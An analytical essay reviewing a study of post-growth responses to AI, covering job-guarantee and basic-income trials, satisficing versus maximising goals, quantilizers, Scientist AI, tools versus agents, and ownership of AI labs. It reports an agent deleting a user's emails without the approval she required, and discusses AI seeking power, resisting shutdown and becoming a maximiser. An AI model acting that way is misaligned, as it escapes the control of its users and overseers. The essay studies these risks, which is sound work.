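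Most of the study's remedies for unemployment would not reach these workers. If an AI system in California replaced a call centre in Manila, the profits would be taxable mainly in the United States, and an American basic income would go to Americans. The Philippine government would have more unemployed people to support and less tax revenue. International ownership of AI, which O'Neill and colleagues also propose, could address this, but only if it included a way to share the profits.

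### A guaranteed job

For people who lose their jobs, O'Neill and colleagues prefer a job guarantee to a basic income. The government would pay people to do useful work that markets undervalue, such as mental health support, teaching and restoring the environment.

The best evidence from a rich country comes from Marienthal, a settlement in the Austrian municipality of Gramatneusiedl. In the early 1930s, after the local factory closed, the psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied how long-term unemployment affected the people there. They concluded that, besides money, work gives people a structure for their day, contact with others, a shared purpose, a recognised place in society and something to do.

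From October 2020 to March 2024, Austria's public employment service offered a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl who had been out of work for at least nine months. To evaluate the programme, Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, divided the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one from each pair to start four months earlier. Everyone first received about eight weeks of training. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a new social enterprise, where they renovated furniture, looked after public gardens or helped elderly neighbours. Participants could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but nobody offered one after the training refused.

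In February 2021, when only the first group had started work, its members had an average income of €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for those still waiting. On a scale from 0 to 1, their wellbeing was 0.73 compared with 0.58, and their sense of social recognition was 0.75 compared with 0.62. Most of the benefits lasted into the following year.

Participants spent an average of 771 days in work over the whole programme, compared with 216 for similar people in nearby towns. Most of the difference came from the subsidised jobs, but participants also spent slightly more time in ordinary jobs. Long-term unemployment nearly disappeared, and Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the programme had pushed other people out of work.

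The programme cost more than paying benefits. In 2023, the research institute INET Oxford reported a forecast that the programme would have no net cost, but spending per person turned out to be 28% higher, at €1,092 a month compared with €850. Kasy and Lehner point out that participants' extra income was about as large as the extra cost, and that the government got some of the money back in taxes.

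A job guarantee for people displaced by AI would be harder to run than the one in Gramatneusiedl, which had a few dozen participants in a labour market that worked normally for almost everyone else. The jobs there paid about €1,500 a month, less than half the local average wage. That was a clear improvement for someone who had been unemployed for years, but a former software developer might not see it as one. The jobs that O'Neill and colleagues have in mind, such as teaching and mental health work, also require years of training.

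### A basic income

OpenAI helped fund the largest American trial of a basic income. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has often said that some form of basic income may become necessary as AI replaces workers. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million that participants received, through a non-profit called OpenResearch. Research grants, including some from the American government, paid for the design and analysis.

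In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied 3,000 people with low incomes, aged 21 to 40, in Texas and Illinois. A random third received $1,000 a month for three years, which raised their household income by about 40%, and the others received $50 a month.

*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a smaller German trial of a similar payment. The trial followed 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years and 1,580 who did not. All were aged 21 to 40, had below-average incomes and lived alone when the trial began.

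| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Average household at the start | About three people | One person |
| Paid work | 1–2 hours a week less; 3.9 percentage points fewer people working or seeking work | No fall in the share working or seeking work |
| Main changes in how people spent their time | More leisure | More sleep and more time with friends |
| Wellbeing | Rose in the first year, then returned to the level of the comparison group | Rose throughout, and was still higher 18 months after the payments ended |

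Bohmann and colleagues think the German payments worked better partly because recipients didn't have to share them with a whole household, as the Americans did. Germans also have nearly universal health insurance and a stronger welfare state. In a report quoted by Futurism, OpenResearch likewise concluded that cash alone can't solve problems such as chronic illness, a lack of childcare and expensive housing. This is good evidence for combining a basic income with public services, since the money goes much further when recipients don't have to spend it on a doctor. O'Neill and colleagues' table, however, presents the two as alternatives.

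Vivalt and colleagues note that other productive activities didn't seem to make up for the fall in working hours among the American recipients. A post-growth economist could count the extra leisure as a benefit, since the recipients had in effect used the money to work slightly shorter weeks. But the extra leisure did not make them feel better for long, which is a difficulty for this view.

A basic income is also expensive because it goes to everyone. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than a tenth of GDP. A job guarantee pays only people who need work, so it would be far cheaper while unemployment stayed low. If AI replaced most workers, most of this cost advantage would disappear.

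### Shorter working hours

Governments could also share out the remaining work. If AI took over a fifth of all work, a four-day week could in principle keep everybody employed. To keep weekly pay the same, employers would have to pay 25% more per hour, which they could afford if the AI was cheap enough.

Shortening the working week to share out jobs works best when people can do each other's work. An unemployed call-centre worker can't cover a surgeon's day off. AI has so far affected some occupations and age groups much more than others, so a shorter week for everyone could leave some employers short of staff while young people in exposed occupations still couldn't find work. The proposal is more convincing as a way to improve jobs. In a 2022 trial, 61 British companies cut employees' hours without cutting pay. Staff reported less stress, and most of the companies kept the shorter week.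 But the companies had volunteered, and there was no comparison group.

### Would a basic income leave a "meaning vacuum"?

O'Neill and colleagues worry that a basic income would give people financial security but nothing worthwhile to do. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh received work, cash of equal value or neither. Work improved their psychological wellbeing substantially more than cash did, and 66% of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a time without pay. An earlier version of the paper (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reported that cash alone brought no improvement and that the benefits of work were concentrated among men.

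This is strong evidence that work can be worth more to people than their wages. But a refugee camp offers very few other ways to spend the day, whereas someone with a basic income in Barcelona could join a choir, look after a parent or study.

Bohmann and her co-authors tested meaning more directly in the German trial by asking people whether they felt a sense of purpose in life. The cash payments raised it by a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person above about 60% of the comparison group. In Marienthal, the guaranteed jobs raised participants' sense of shared purpose from 0.55 to 0.62, but this could easily have been chance, since only 43 people answered the question. The most direct evidence on purpose in a rich country is therefore stronger for cash payments than for guaranteed jobs.

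The German trial doesn't settle the matter, because most recipients stayed in work and knew that the payments would end after three years. According to DW, Germany's international broadcaster, they continued to work an average of 40 hours a week and were more likely than the comparison group to change jobs. Bohmann and colleagues think that staying in work probably contributed to the improvement. The cash gave people who already had work more control over their lives. Nobody has tested a permanent basic income among people whose work has disappeared.

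These trials suggest that the "meaning vacuum" is a misleading objection to a basic income. If people lose their sense of purpose when AI takes their jobs, the loss of work is the cause, and they would be even worse off without the money. A government that pays a basic income can also offer jobs to people who want them.

An example from O'Neill and colleagues also counts against their objection. To show that people can build an identity outside paid work, they point to retirees, who turn to learning, nature, civic life and caring for others. But a pension is much like a basic income for older people, so if retirees can live meaningful lives on a pension, an income without a job doesn't necessarily create a vacuum.

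Research on retirement gives this example some support. Retiring seems to increase many people's sense of purpose, particularly if they disliked their jobs. But *Does Being Active Mean Being Purposeful in Older Adulthood?* (2020) found that purpose declined faster among retired people than among others, though the decline was slower among those with more leisure activities. Retirees may therefore need something to do, but not necessarily a job.

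Retirees also differ from the people AI seems to be affecting first. They have usually had a career, expected it to end and have friends who are retired too. A 23-year-old who can't find a first job has none of these advantages, and would probably benefit more from a guaranteed job than from a pension, at least while most people the same age are working. If AI eventually left very little work for anyone, people would feel less shame about not having a job, and the lives of today's retirees would be a better guide to how people might spend their time.

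## Would AI be safer with limited goals, or as a tool that does not act?

O'Neill and colleagues mostly propose changes to the economy around AI, but two of their remedies would change AI itself. They want developers to give AI systems limited goals instead of having them maximise something, and to favour tools that people use over agents that act on their own.

### What goes wrong when AI maximises one thing

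The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It ends up converting all the matter it can reach, including people, into paperclips. It does this without hating anyone, because human bodies contain usable atoms and its goal doesn't include human survival.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when omitting something from a goal does serious harm. In their main example, the designers of a website care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of people's interactions, the variety of what they see and the wellbeing of the community. Each gets a score, and the site's overall value is the sum of the scores. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, which the site reaches by scoring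 5 on each.

Revenue is much easier to measure than community wellbeing, so the designers tell the AI to maximise only revenue and quality. The numbers below show what could happen from one possible starting point.

| | Revenue | Quality | Variety | Wellbeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Partway | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5.7 | 19.7 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

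The AI improves the site at first, because revenue is low and easy to raise. But as it keeps raising revenue, it takes attention away from everything its goal leaves out. Someone who tested it only briefly would think it was working well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI settles on a final state, whatever its goal omits ends up at the lowest possible level. They also show that, roughly, the damage has no limit if an omitted good can keep getting worse and no achievable amount of the other goods can make up for it.

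GDP omits unpaid care, leisure and most environmental damage, so this result supports O'Neill and colleagues' warning about an AI told to maximise GDP. The result applies equally to an AI told to minimise hospital waiting times or plant as many trees as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people keep revising the goal as its effects become clear, or limit how much the AI changes the world overall.

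### Several thresholds at once

O'Neill and colleagues propose satisficing instead. The economist Herbert Simon used this word for choosing an option that is good enough rather than searching for the best. O'Neill and his co-authors ask for more than that. In their definition, an AI or a society has to meet several thresholds together, and doing well on one can't compensate for missing another:

xᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every social measure, and yⱼ ≤ cⱼ for every environmental one

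Here mᵢ is the minimum people need and cⱼ is the most pressure the environment can take. A country with no schools fails, however much food it has.

Limited goals leave room for things that designers forget, but they give the AI no reason to provide them. On the website, the designers could set thresholds of 4 for revenue and 6 for quality, which would use 52 of the 100 available points (4² + 6²). The other 48 could give variety and wellbeing 4.9 each, bringing the total for all four to 19.8. But the AI would meet its goal just as well with variety and wellbeing at zero.

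O'Neill and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They say satisficing means finding an outcome that passes every test without pursuing "any single objective to the extreme". They don't explain how an AI would recognise an extreme, which is what an engineer would most need to know.

The Doughnut supplies the thresholds, with social minimums on its inner ring and planetary boundaries on its outer ring. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity now exceeds seven of the nine boundaries, up from six when Kallis and colleagues wrote, while billions of people still can't meet their essential needs.

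To show how the Doughnut could guide AI, O'Neill and colleagues compare the world in 2022 with an imaginary future in which AI has these effects:

| | Improves | Worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Social measures | Health, education, access to energy, connectivity | Employment, equality, social cohesion |
| Environmental measures | Land conversion, nutrient pollution | Climate change, water use |

New technology brings the social improvements, but people benefit unequally. More precise farming reduces damage to land and water, while data centres use more water and emit more carbon. The scenario is a good reason to look at several measures, because GDP might well rise throughout without reflecting any of the five losses.

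However, the diagram doesn't fully follow the rule against trading one need for another. Where the original data had several indicators for one part of the Doughnut, O'Neill and colleagues averaged them. Suppose 10% of people lack electricity and 30% lack clean cooking fuel, an average of 20%. If everyone gets electricity but the share without clean fuel rises to 40%, the average is still 20%. A government or an AI that used these averages as thresholds could neglect the people without clean fuel.

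An AI could also meet thresholds in monstrous ways. Many social measures in the Doughnut are shares of the population, while the environmental ones mostly depend on total human pressure, so an AI could improve both by getting rid of the poorest billion people. Anyone who supports the Doughnut would reject this plan because of values that the thresholds don't contain. An AI told to bring humanity into the Doughnut would need those values too, so the original alignment problem remains.

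O'Neill and colleagues also want the Doughnut to provide indicators for the "Earth alignment" principle. *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney, Luers and colleagues, 2025) proposed this principle to guide AI towards "planetary stability". Creutzig is an author of both papers. According to ERI, a climate organisation that Gaffney co-founded, the principle calls for AI companies' business models to align with halving emissions every decade, or cutting them by about 6.7% a year. A company can check its own emissions against that target. Its contribution to planetary stability is much harder to determine, especially if its products reduce some people's emissions and increase others'.

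### A moderate society can still build an extreme machine

A post-growth society doesn't automatically build AI with limited goals. Its public hospitals could tell an AI to make waiting times as short as possible, and the AI might send patients home too early. A retailer in a growth-oriented society could pursue profit by giving an AI a satisficing goal, such as keeping between 100 and 200 shirts in stock.

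Developers in a post-growth country would still optimise, because that is how they train models. But this doesn't necessarily produce a system that tries to maximise its reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) notes that rewards change how a system behaves but don't guarantee that it will pursue them in new situations. O'Neill and colleagues' proposal to replace optimising with satisficing could apply to the economy, the training method or the finished system's goal, but only the last would directly prevent a paperclip disaster.

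### Would a satisficing AI stop at enough?

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) considered an AI whose goal is met once its expected result reaches a target. If the target is nine paperclips, the AI can stop when it is 90% sure it has made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Readers of Armstrong's post pointed out that this target also permits extreme gambles. A one-in-a-billion chance of making ten billion paperclips gives an average of ten, so it meets the target, although the AI will almost certainly make none. Designers can prevent this by giving no credit for paperclips beyond the ninth. But if the AI then maximises its expected credit, it can always gain a little by becoming more certain that it has made nine. It might count them again and again, or stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished counting.

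Designers could tell the AI to stop once it is 99% certain that it has met its goal. It would then not need to take control of anything to reach 99.9%, but it would have no reason to avoid doing so either, because both plans would count as good enough. Someone still has to specify how the AI chooses between acceptable plans, and much of the safety depends on that rule.

Armstrong's main objection is that an AI able to modify itself could meet its target by becoming a maximiser. One reader illustrated this with a game show in which a contestant wants an average of at least nine paperclips. She tosses a coin and gets eight if she loses. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. To raise that to nine, she has to become a maximiser before the game begins, so that she will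 hold out for ten if she wins.

An AI could also leave itself unchanged and build a maximiser to do the work, and that maximiser might keep running after the target was met. Armstrong concludes that we should expect satisficers to be about as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers rule out such behaviour. That is too strong for easy targets, because an AI that can make nine paperclips with an ordinary machine has little need to build anything more powerful. The worry is more serious for hard targets, such as bringing eight billion people into the Doughnut. That would mean transforming the world's farms, energy systems and distribution of income, and an AI would need enormous power to do it alone.

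### Do more thresholds make AI safer?

Some of Armstrong's readers thought it would help that the Doughnut has many thresholds rather than one. An AI that maximised one good could easily ruin another that its goal also required. The more goods its goal includes, the more likely that anything the designers forgot is connected to one of them. For example, an AI that has to protect health can't completely neglect clean air, even if nobody mentioned it.

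Another comment replied that several targets can become one. If U₁ and U₂ are two goods and N₁ and N₂ are their thresholds, the AI can look only at the worse result:

U₃ = min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)

It then needs an average U₃ above zero. This formula keeps the rule that one good can't replace another, but it gives an AI a single number to maximise, so having many thresholds doesn't by itself prevent maximising.

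The combined target is also stricter than the two separate ones. Suppose that food is 3 units above its threshold and water is 1 below in half of all years, and the reverse is true in the other half. Both average 1 unit above their thresholds, so an AI with separate targets for the averages would meet them. But it would miss the combined target, because either food or water is 1 unit short every year. Designers who want everyone to have enough of both every year would need the combined target.

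*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that comes close to the study's definition. The agent tracks several measures without merging them into one score or trying to maximise any of them. A user gives it a set of acceptable results, such as buying ten apples or oranges in any combination for no more than €1 each.

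Before acting, the agent estimates which totals it can still reach. It then chooses actions, sometimes partly at random, that keep the expected total in the acceptable set. It also works out what it would need to achieve from each situation that could follow, and repeats the process until the task is over. Because many actions are usually acceptable, the designers can make the agent choose cautious ones. This partly answers the question of how an AI should choose between plans that are all good enough.

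Dima and colleagues prove that the method works, but only for an agent that has a complete model of a finite world and never returns to an earlier situation. The proof also guarantees only that the agent meets its target on average, not on each attempt. If a town needs 100 tonnes of food, a plan with an equal chance of delivering 200 tonnes or nothing meets the target on average, but the town would starve half the time. An AI that applied the Doughnut this way would need extra rules about risk.

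### Limited goals and the pursuit of power

Turner and Tadepalli found that many kinds of decision-maker, not only maximisers, tend to keep their options open. In their Pac-Man example, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he can reach either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Suppose that a designer assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple, in any order. The ghost has the highest value in only two of the six possible orders, so a maximiser survives in the other four.

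A simple satisficer is no better at avoiding this tendency. If it accepts any result worth at least 5 and chooses between acceptable results at random, it also survives two-thirds of the time on average. Staying alive gives it more ways to get an acceptable result, whichever rule it follows. In the real world, money, computing power and freedom from human control could keep options open in the same way.

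Turner and Tadepalli's result concerns a large range of possible goals. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they could choose one that makes shutting down attractive. But the tendency appears when people can redirect a system to many different goals, and this flexibility also makes general-purpose AI useful. Few people would buy an agent that avoided the tendency by doing the same thing whatever its instructions.

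### Choosing from ordinary plans

A quantilizer is an agent that avoids extreme plans by choosing among actions people might ordinarily take. It ranks a distribution of these actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best fraction, q, and picks one of those at random. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the idea, which the institute's researcher Jessica Taylor developed.

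The chance of choosing any action is then limited:

P(a) ≤ γ(a) ÷ q

Here γ(a) is the action's ordinary probability. The actions the agent keeps have a combined probability of q, so dividing each action's probability by q makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans, each with a probability of 0.001. One is a disaster, but it ranks best under the AI's incomplete goal. A maximiser would choose it every time. If q is 0.1, a quantilizer picks at random from the top 100 plans, so it chooses the disaster with a probability of 0.01.

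| q | Plans the agent keeps | Chance of choosing the disaster | Limit on expected harm, compared with ordinary plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | The same |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% | 1,000 times |

The limit on harm holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. If ordinary plans do an average of $100 of damage that the goal leaves out, a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 will do at most $1,000 on average. *When to use quantilization* (Ryan Carey, 2019) separates the explicit utility that the agent uses to rank its actions from the implicit loss that it can't observe. The limit applies to the implicit loss. A quantilizer can also avoid Armstrong's problem, because people rarely carry out a task by building an all-powerful maximiser.

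Developers already do something similar when they have a language model write ten answers and keep the best. This makes no answer more than ten times as likely as before. But that limit is reassuring only if the model's usual answers are safe, and a model already trained hard on a flawed reward may usually give bad ones.

The guarantee weakens quickly when an agent makes many decisions. If each of the agent's decisions carries a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 decisions is 63%, compared with about 10% for someone who chose from ordinary plans. The increase in risk can be much larger if a disaster requires a particular combination of steps. If each step becomes ten times as likely, a sequence of ten becomes ten billion times as likely. The agent could avoid this by choosing the entire plan at once, but then somebody would need to know what an ordinary plan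 of that length looks like.

MIRI acknowledges that the method also works badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls quantilizers more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. They would also be an odd choice for the study's purpose, because their safety comes from staying close to what people already do, and that behavior has taken humanity past seven planetary boundaries.

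### Do language models respect "enough"?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could keep to limited goals over a long series of decisions. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did four simple tasks ten times, with 100 steps each time. Each model could see the results of all its earlier choices.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep one quantity near a target | Both models mostly succeeded |
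| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both models sometimes raised one far beyond its target |
| Build up two totals evenly | Both models tended to put everything into one |
| Harvest a resource that grows back | Claude took too much and GPT-4o mini took too little |

The failures usually came after a good start. In one attempt, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their target of 100 for 41 steps, then started raising one, which finished 227 above the target. In another, it kept adding until the quantity was 10,978 above the target. The models received points for consuming more, but they weren't exploiting a loophole. In one step near the end of that attempt, GPT-4o mini earned 325 points for consumption and lost nearly 110,000 for exceeding the target.

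In the task with two totals, Claude began by dividing ten units fairly evenly between them. By the eleventh step it was giving all ten to the first, and it kept doing so until the totals were 1,076 and 154. Telling the models explicitly to balance the two totals improved their results but didn't eliminate the failures.

These results are a warning about the study's proposal, because a model that handles one threshold well may still fail with two, and the Doughnut has about twenty. They don't show how often this happens, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples of failures rather than overall scores. The two models were also small and date from 2024, and more capable ones may well do much better at such simple arithmetic. But competing goals can also cause trouble in less artificial tasks. Telling Eric So's financial assistants to pursue safety as well as profit did little to stop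 them dismissing warnings.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. A model may copy the pattern of its own recent answers instead of returning to its instructions. Its training may also have rewarded it for the sum of several scores, so that ten points for helpfulness and none for safety counted as much as five for each. If each score x instead counts as ln(1 + x), the balanced result totals 3.6 and the lopsided one 2.4.

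They therefore propose training models on rewards with diminishing returns. The models would still optimise, but moderation would be their best strategy. O'Neill and colleagues contrast optimising with satisficing, but an AI that maximises a well-designed goal can be more moderate than a satisficing AI that accepts any plan above a badly chosen threshold.

### Tools that leave people in control

O'Neill and colleagues also propose favouring AI that helps people make decisions over AI that makes decisions for them. They take the idea from the social critic Ivan Illich, who distinguished industrial tools from convivial ones in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). Industrial tools make people dependent and can create a "radical monopoly", in which alternatives disappear. Cars create one when a city spreads out so much that nobody can walk to work. Convivial tools, such as bicycles, give people more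 freedom and remain under their control.

O'Neill and colleagues think AI can be convivial as a tool but not as an agent that reduces human autonomy. They give AlphaFold as an example of useful AI that doesn't act. A biologist gives it a protein's sequence, it predicts the protein's shape, and the biologist decides what to do next.

However, a tool isn't necessarily convivial. A student can come to depend on a chatbot to write essays, even though the chatbot never acts on its own. If one company owns the chatbot, that company can raise the price or change the answers. An agent can also make someone more independent. It might let a person who can't use a keyboard book a train or apply for a job without another person's help. Illich's test is about who gains control, so developers can't pass it simply by removing an AI's ability to act.

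The distinction between AI that acts and AI that assists seems to matter for jobs, since employment of young Americans fell mainly in occupations where people had Claude do tasks for them. But people in other occupations used the same model as an assistant, so a company can't protect workers merely by calling its product a tool.

### How a "Scientist AI" would work

The most ambitious proposal for AI that doesn't act is "Scientist AI", from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues. O'Neill and his co-authors endorse this system, which would explain the world instead of trying to change it. One of its two main parts would propose theories to explain the available evidence, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The system would treat a sentence on a website as evidence that somebody wrote it, without assuming that the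 sentence is true.

Scientist AI could also check the plans of AI agents. Suppose an agent wants to install a software update at a power station. The system would consider each theory of how the power station works and calculate

P(harm) = Σ P(theory given the evidence) × P(harm if the theory is true)

Suppose a theory with a 90% chance of being correct gives the update a 0.1% risk of causing harm, and a theory with a 10% chance gives it a 30% risk. The total risk is about 3.1%, so a system with a 1% limit would block the update. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and let the agent continue.

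This handles unknown dangers better than a fixed list of thresholds, because it makes the system more cautious when a plausible theory predicts disaster. But nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the calculation, and the approximation might be least accurate in unfamiliar situations, where people would need it most. The system's predictions could also affect the world even though it had no goal. If people trusted it and it predicted a run on a bank, the prediction could start one.

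In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop this approach with about $30 million from donors. That is a small fraction of what the leading companies spend on AI agents. Even if Scientist AI works, it would have to compete with those agents, or its developers would have to persuade the companies to use it to check their agents.

### Why people buy agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would tend to outperform tools, because waiting for a person to make each decision is slow and expensive. Agents can also learn by trying things and seeing what happens, whereas a tool must rely on the information people give it.

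Suppose a task has 50 steps and a worker earns $60 an hour. With a tool, the worker spends two minutes on each step, which costs $100. With an agent, the worker spends ten minutes checking the finished result, which costs $10. The agent saves $90, but if it has a 2% chance of making a mistake that causes a $5,000 loss, the expected loss is $100, and a company that bears all of it should prefer the tool. If other people bear most of the loss, the company will still save money on average by using the agent.

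People's choices in 2026 suggest that many will accept the risk. OpenClaw, a free personal agent that connects a language model to its user's email, calendar and messages, became popular around the world early that year. People adopted it without pressure from an employer because they wanted software that would do their chores, not just a chatbot that told them how.

This is a problem for O'Neill and colleagues' proposal, but it isn't strong evidence for their view that growth is to blame. A workers' cooperative would also like to spend ten minutes on a task instead of 100, and a public hospital with too few nurses might want an agent even more than a profitable company would. Profit matters most when a company can keep the savings and leave others with the damage. Competition also makes restraint harder. A developer that sells only tools may lose customers to one that sells agents, and its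 researchers will work more slowly if they can't use agents.

### Connecting a tool to actions

A short program can turn a capable tool, such as a language model, into an agent. The program prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats. The model still only produces text, but the whole system can send messages, spend money or change files.

Scientist AI could face the same problem. Even if it had no desire for money, someone who did could ask it which sequence of commands would be most likely to empty a bank account, then have a program run them. Its developers could block such questions and keep the model on their own computers, but these protections depend on the developers' rules and security, not on the system's lack of goals.

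A tool can also be dangerous without any connection to the world. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed their drug-discovery software to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it suggested 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Making the chemicals would still have been a real obstacle, but the software had made designing them much easier.

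The usual safeguard for an AI that can act is to have a person approve each action. This becomes less reliable as the AI becomes more useful. Someone who has to approve 200 requests a day, almost all of them harmless, will probably stop reading them carefully. The AI may also fail to ask. In February 2026, a safety researcher at Meta reported that OpenClaw had started deleting her emails even though she had told it to check with her first.

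Restricting what an agent's account can do is more dependable than relying on the agent to remember an instruction. If the email provider lets the agent draft messages but not send or delete them, the agent can't empty the inbox, whatever goal it has. But the user then has to press "send" on every message, which makes the agent less convenient.

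## Would different owners and rules make AI development safer?

An AI laboratory can delay a model for safety only if someone has the power to order the delay and a reason to do so. O'Neill and colleagues propose several ways to change who holds that power. Companies could become not-for-profits or worker cooperatives. A government could nationalise AI development, or several governments could share it in an institute modelled on CERN. They also propose that the world govern AI as a commons, a resource that its users manage together.

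| Proposal | Who decides | Incentive that weakens | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not-for-profit laboratory | A board with a stated social purpose | Earning profits for owners | Paying for chips and staff, keeping up with rivals |
| Worker cooperative | The staff, with one vote each | Pleasing outside investors | The staff's own income, keeping up with rivals |
| Nationalisation | A government | Commercial profit | Military and economic rivalry with other states |
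| International institute | Member governments | Rivalry between members | Rivalry with outsiders and with members' own projects |
| Commons | Users, citizens and governments at several levels | Gaining by ignoring shared rules | Developers who stay outside the rules |

### Not-for-profit laboratories

A not-for-profit can earn money but can't pay it out to owners. OpenAI began as one in 2015. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead.

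A year later, OpenAI's leaders decided that donations would not pay for enough computing power. They created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and left the non-profit's board in charge. In November 2023 that board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it would have had little left to control without the staff and Microsoft's computers.

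In October 2025, OpenAI removed the caps and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a social purpose as well as its shareholders' returns. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI had originally planned for the non-profit to give up control, but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit's legal form had some effect, because it gave public officials a say in what happened to a charity's assets, but it did not keep OpenAI out of the AI race.

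Anthropic has limited its shareholders' power even more. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees aren't allowed to own Anthropic stock directly, elects most of the company's board.

Outside shareholders cannot vote out most of Anthropic's directors, so Anthropic should be one of the slowest AI companies if shareholder votes are the main reason companies race. Yet METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and the company cited its rivals when it loosened its promise to pause. This is only one company, though, and investors can influence it without voting because it needs their money to buy chips. The directors' protection from removal may also have made it easier for Anthropic to postpone its next training run, but nothing in the company's structure requires it to slow down.

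### Worker cooperatives

O'Neill and his co-authors also want staff to own companies and vote on their decisions. That would give more power to employees who worry about safety, some of whom have resigned because they had no other way to object. It would also give the same power to colleagues who want to develop AI faster.

Suppose a laboratory is a cooperative whose 2,000 members expect to share a surplus of $4 billion this year, and a safety delay would halve that surplus. Each member would lose $1 million. A pension fund that owned 0.1% of an ordinary company with the same profits would lose $2 million, spread across all its pensioners. Cooperative members could therefore have a much stronger financial reason to vote against the delay than the owners of an ordinary company. OpenAI's employees were in a similar position in 2023, when many were about to sell shares at a price that valued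 the company at around $86 billion. They probably had other reasons for wanting Altman back too, but the episode is a reason not to assume that staff would vote for caution.

Cooperatives look more useful for another of the study's aims, protecting jobs from automation. When one cooperative in the Mondragon group in Spain's Basque Country runs short of work, its members can often move to another. Cooperatives are still exposed to competition, though. Fagor, Mondragon's household appliance maker, went bankrupt in 2013.

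O'Neill and colleagues also consider public ownership because AI affects everyone, not just the people who build it.

### National and international laboratories

O'Neill and colleagues support nationalisation by quoting Leopold Aschenbrenner, who calls it "an *insane* proposition" that the American government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. But Aschenbrenner wants a government project largely so that the United States can stay ahead of China. He would replace a race between companies with a race between states, which could be more dangerous.

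State direction doesn't remove the pursuit of growth either. In 2017, China's government announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year. Most leading Chinese developers are private companies, but the state set these goals.

A public laboratory can show more restraint if nobody expects it to build the best model. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods anyone can inspect. They left out material from websites that had asked AI developers not to use it, even if they had collected it before the request. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models, so its developers could leave out data without giving up a lead, but for the same reason it did not slow the leading companies.

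Nationalisation would also concentrate power. Amodei warns that a government with a fully automated drone army could use it to keep itself in power, because the machines might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse. He has a commercial interest in keeping AI companies private, but the objection doesn't depend on that interest. If a government owned the only powerful AI, fewer outsiders could check what it was doing.

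An international institute would spread that power among its members. At CERN, each member state has one vote on the governing council and pays according to its national income. CERN's founding agreement bans military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. An AI institute could copy the ban, although the same model might be useful to both a hospital and an army. Publishing all its results would be unsafe if they included a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

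Whether the institute reduced the race would depend on what its members did with their existing projects. Armstrong and his co-authors model a case in which skill and risk-taking matter equally, teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. With two teams, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both join the institute and close their own laboratories, only one team is left and it chooses complete safety. If they join but keep their laboratories, there are three teams and the chance rises to 67%. CERN never had a monopoly, and American physicists competed with it to find the Higgs boson. They lost only some prestige when CERN won, so nobody had to settle who would be allowed to compete.

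### Is AI a commons?

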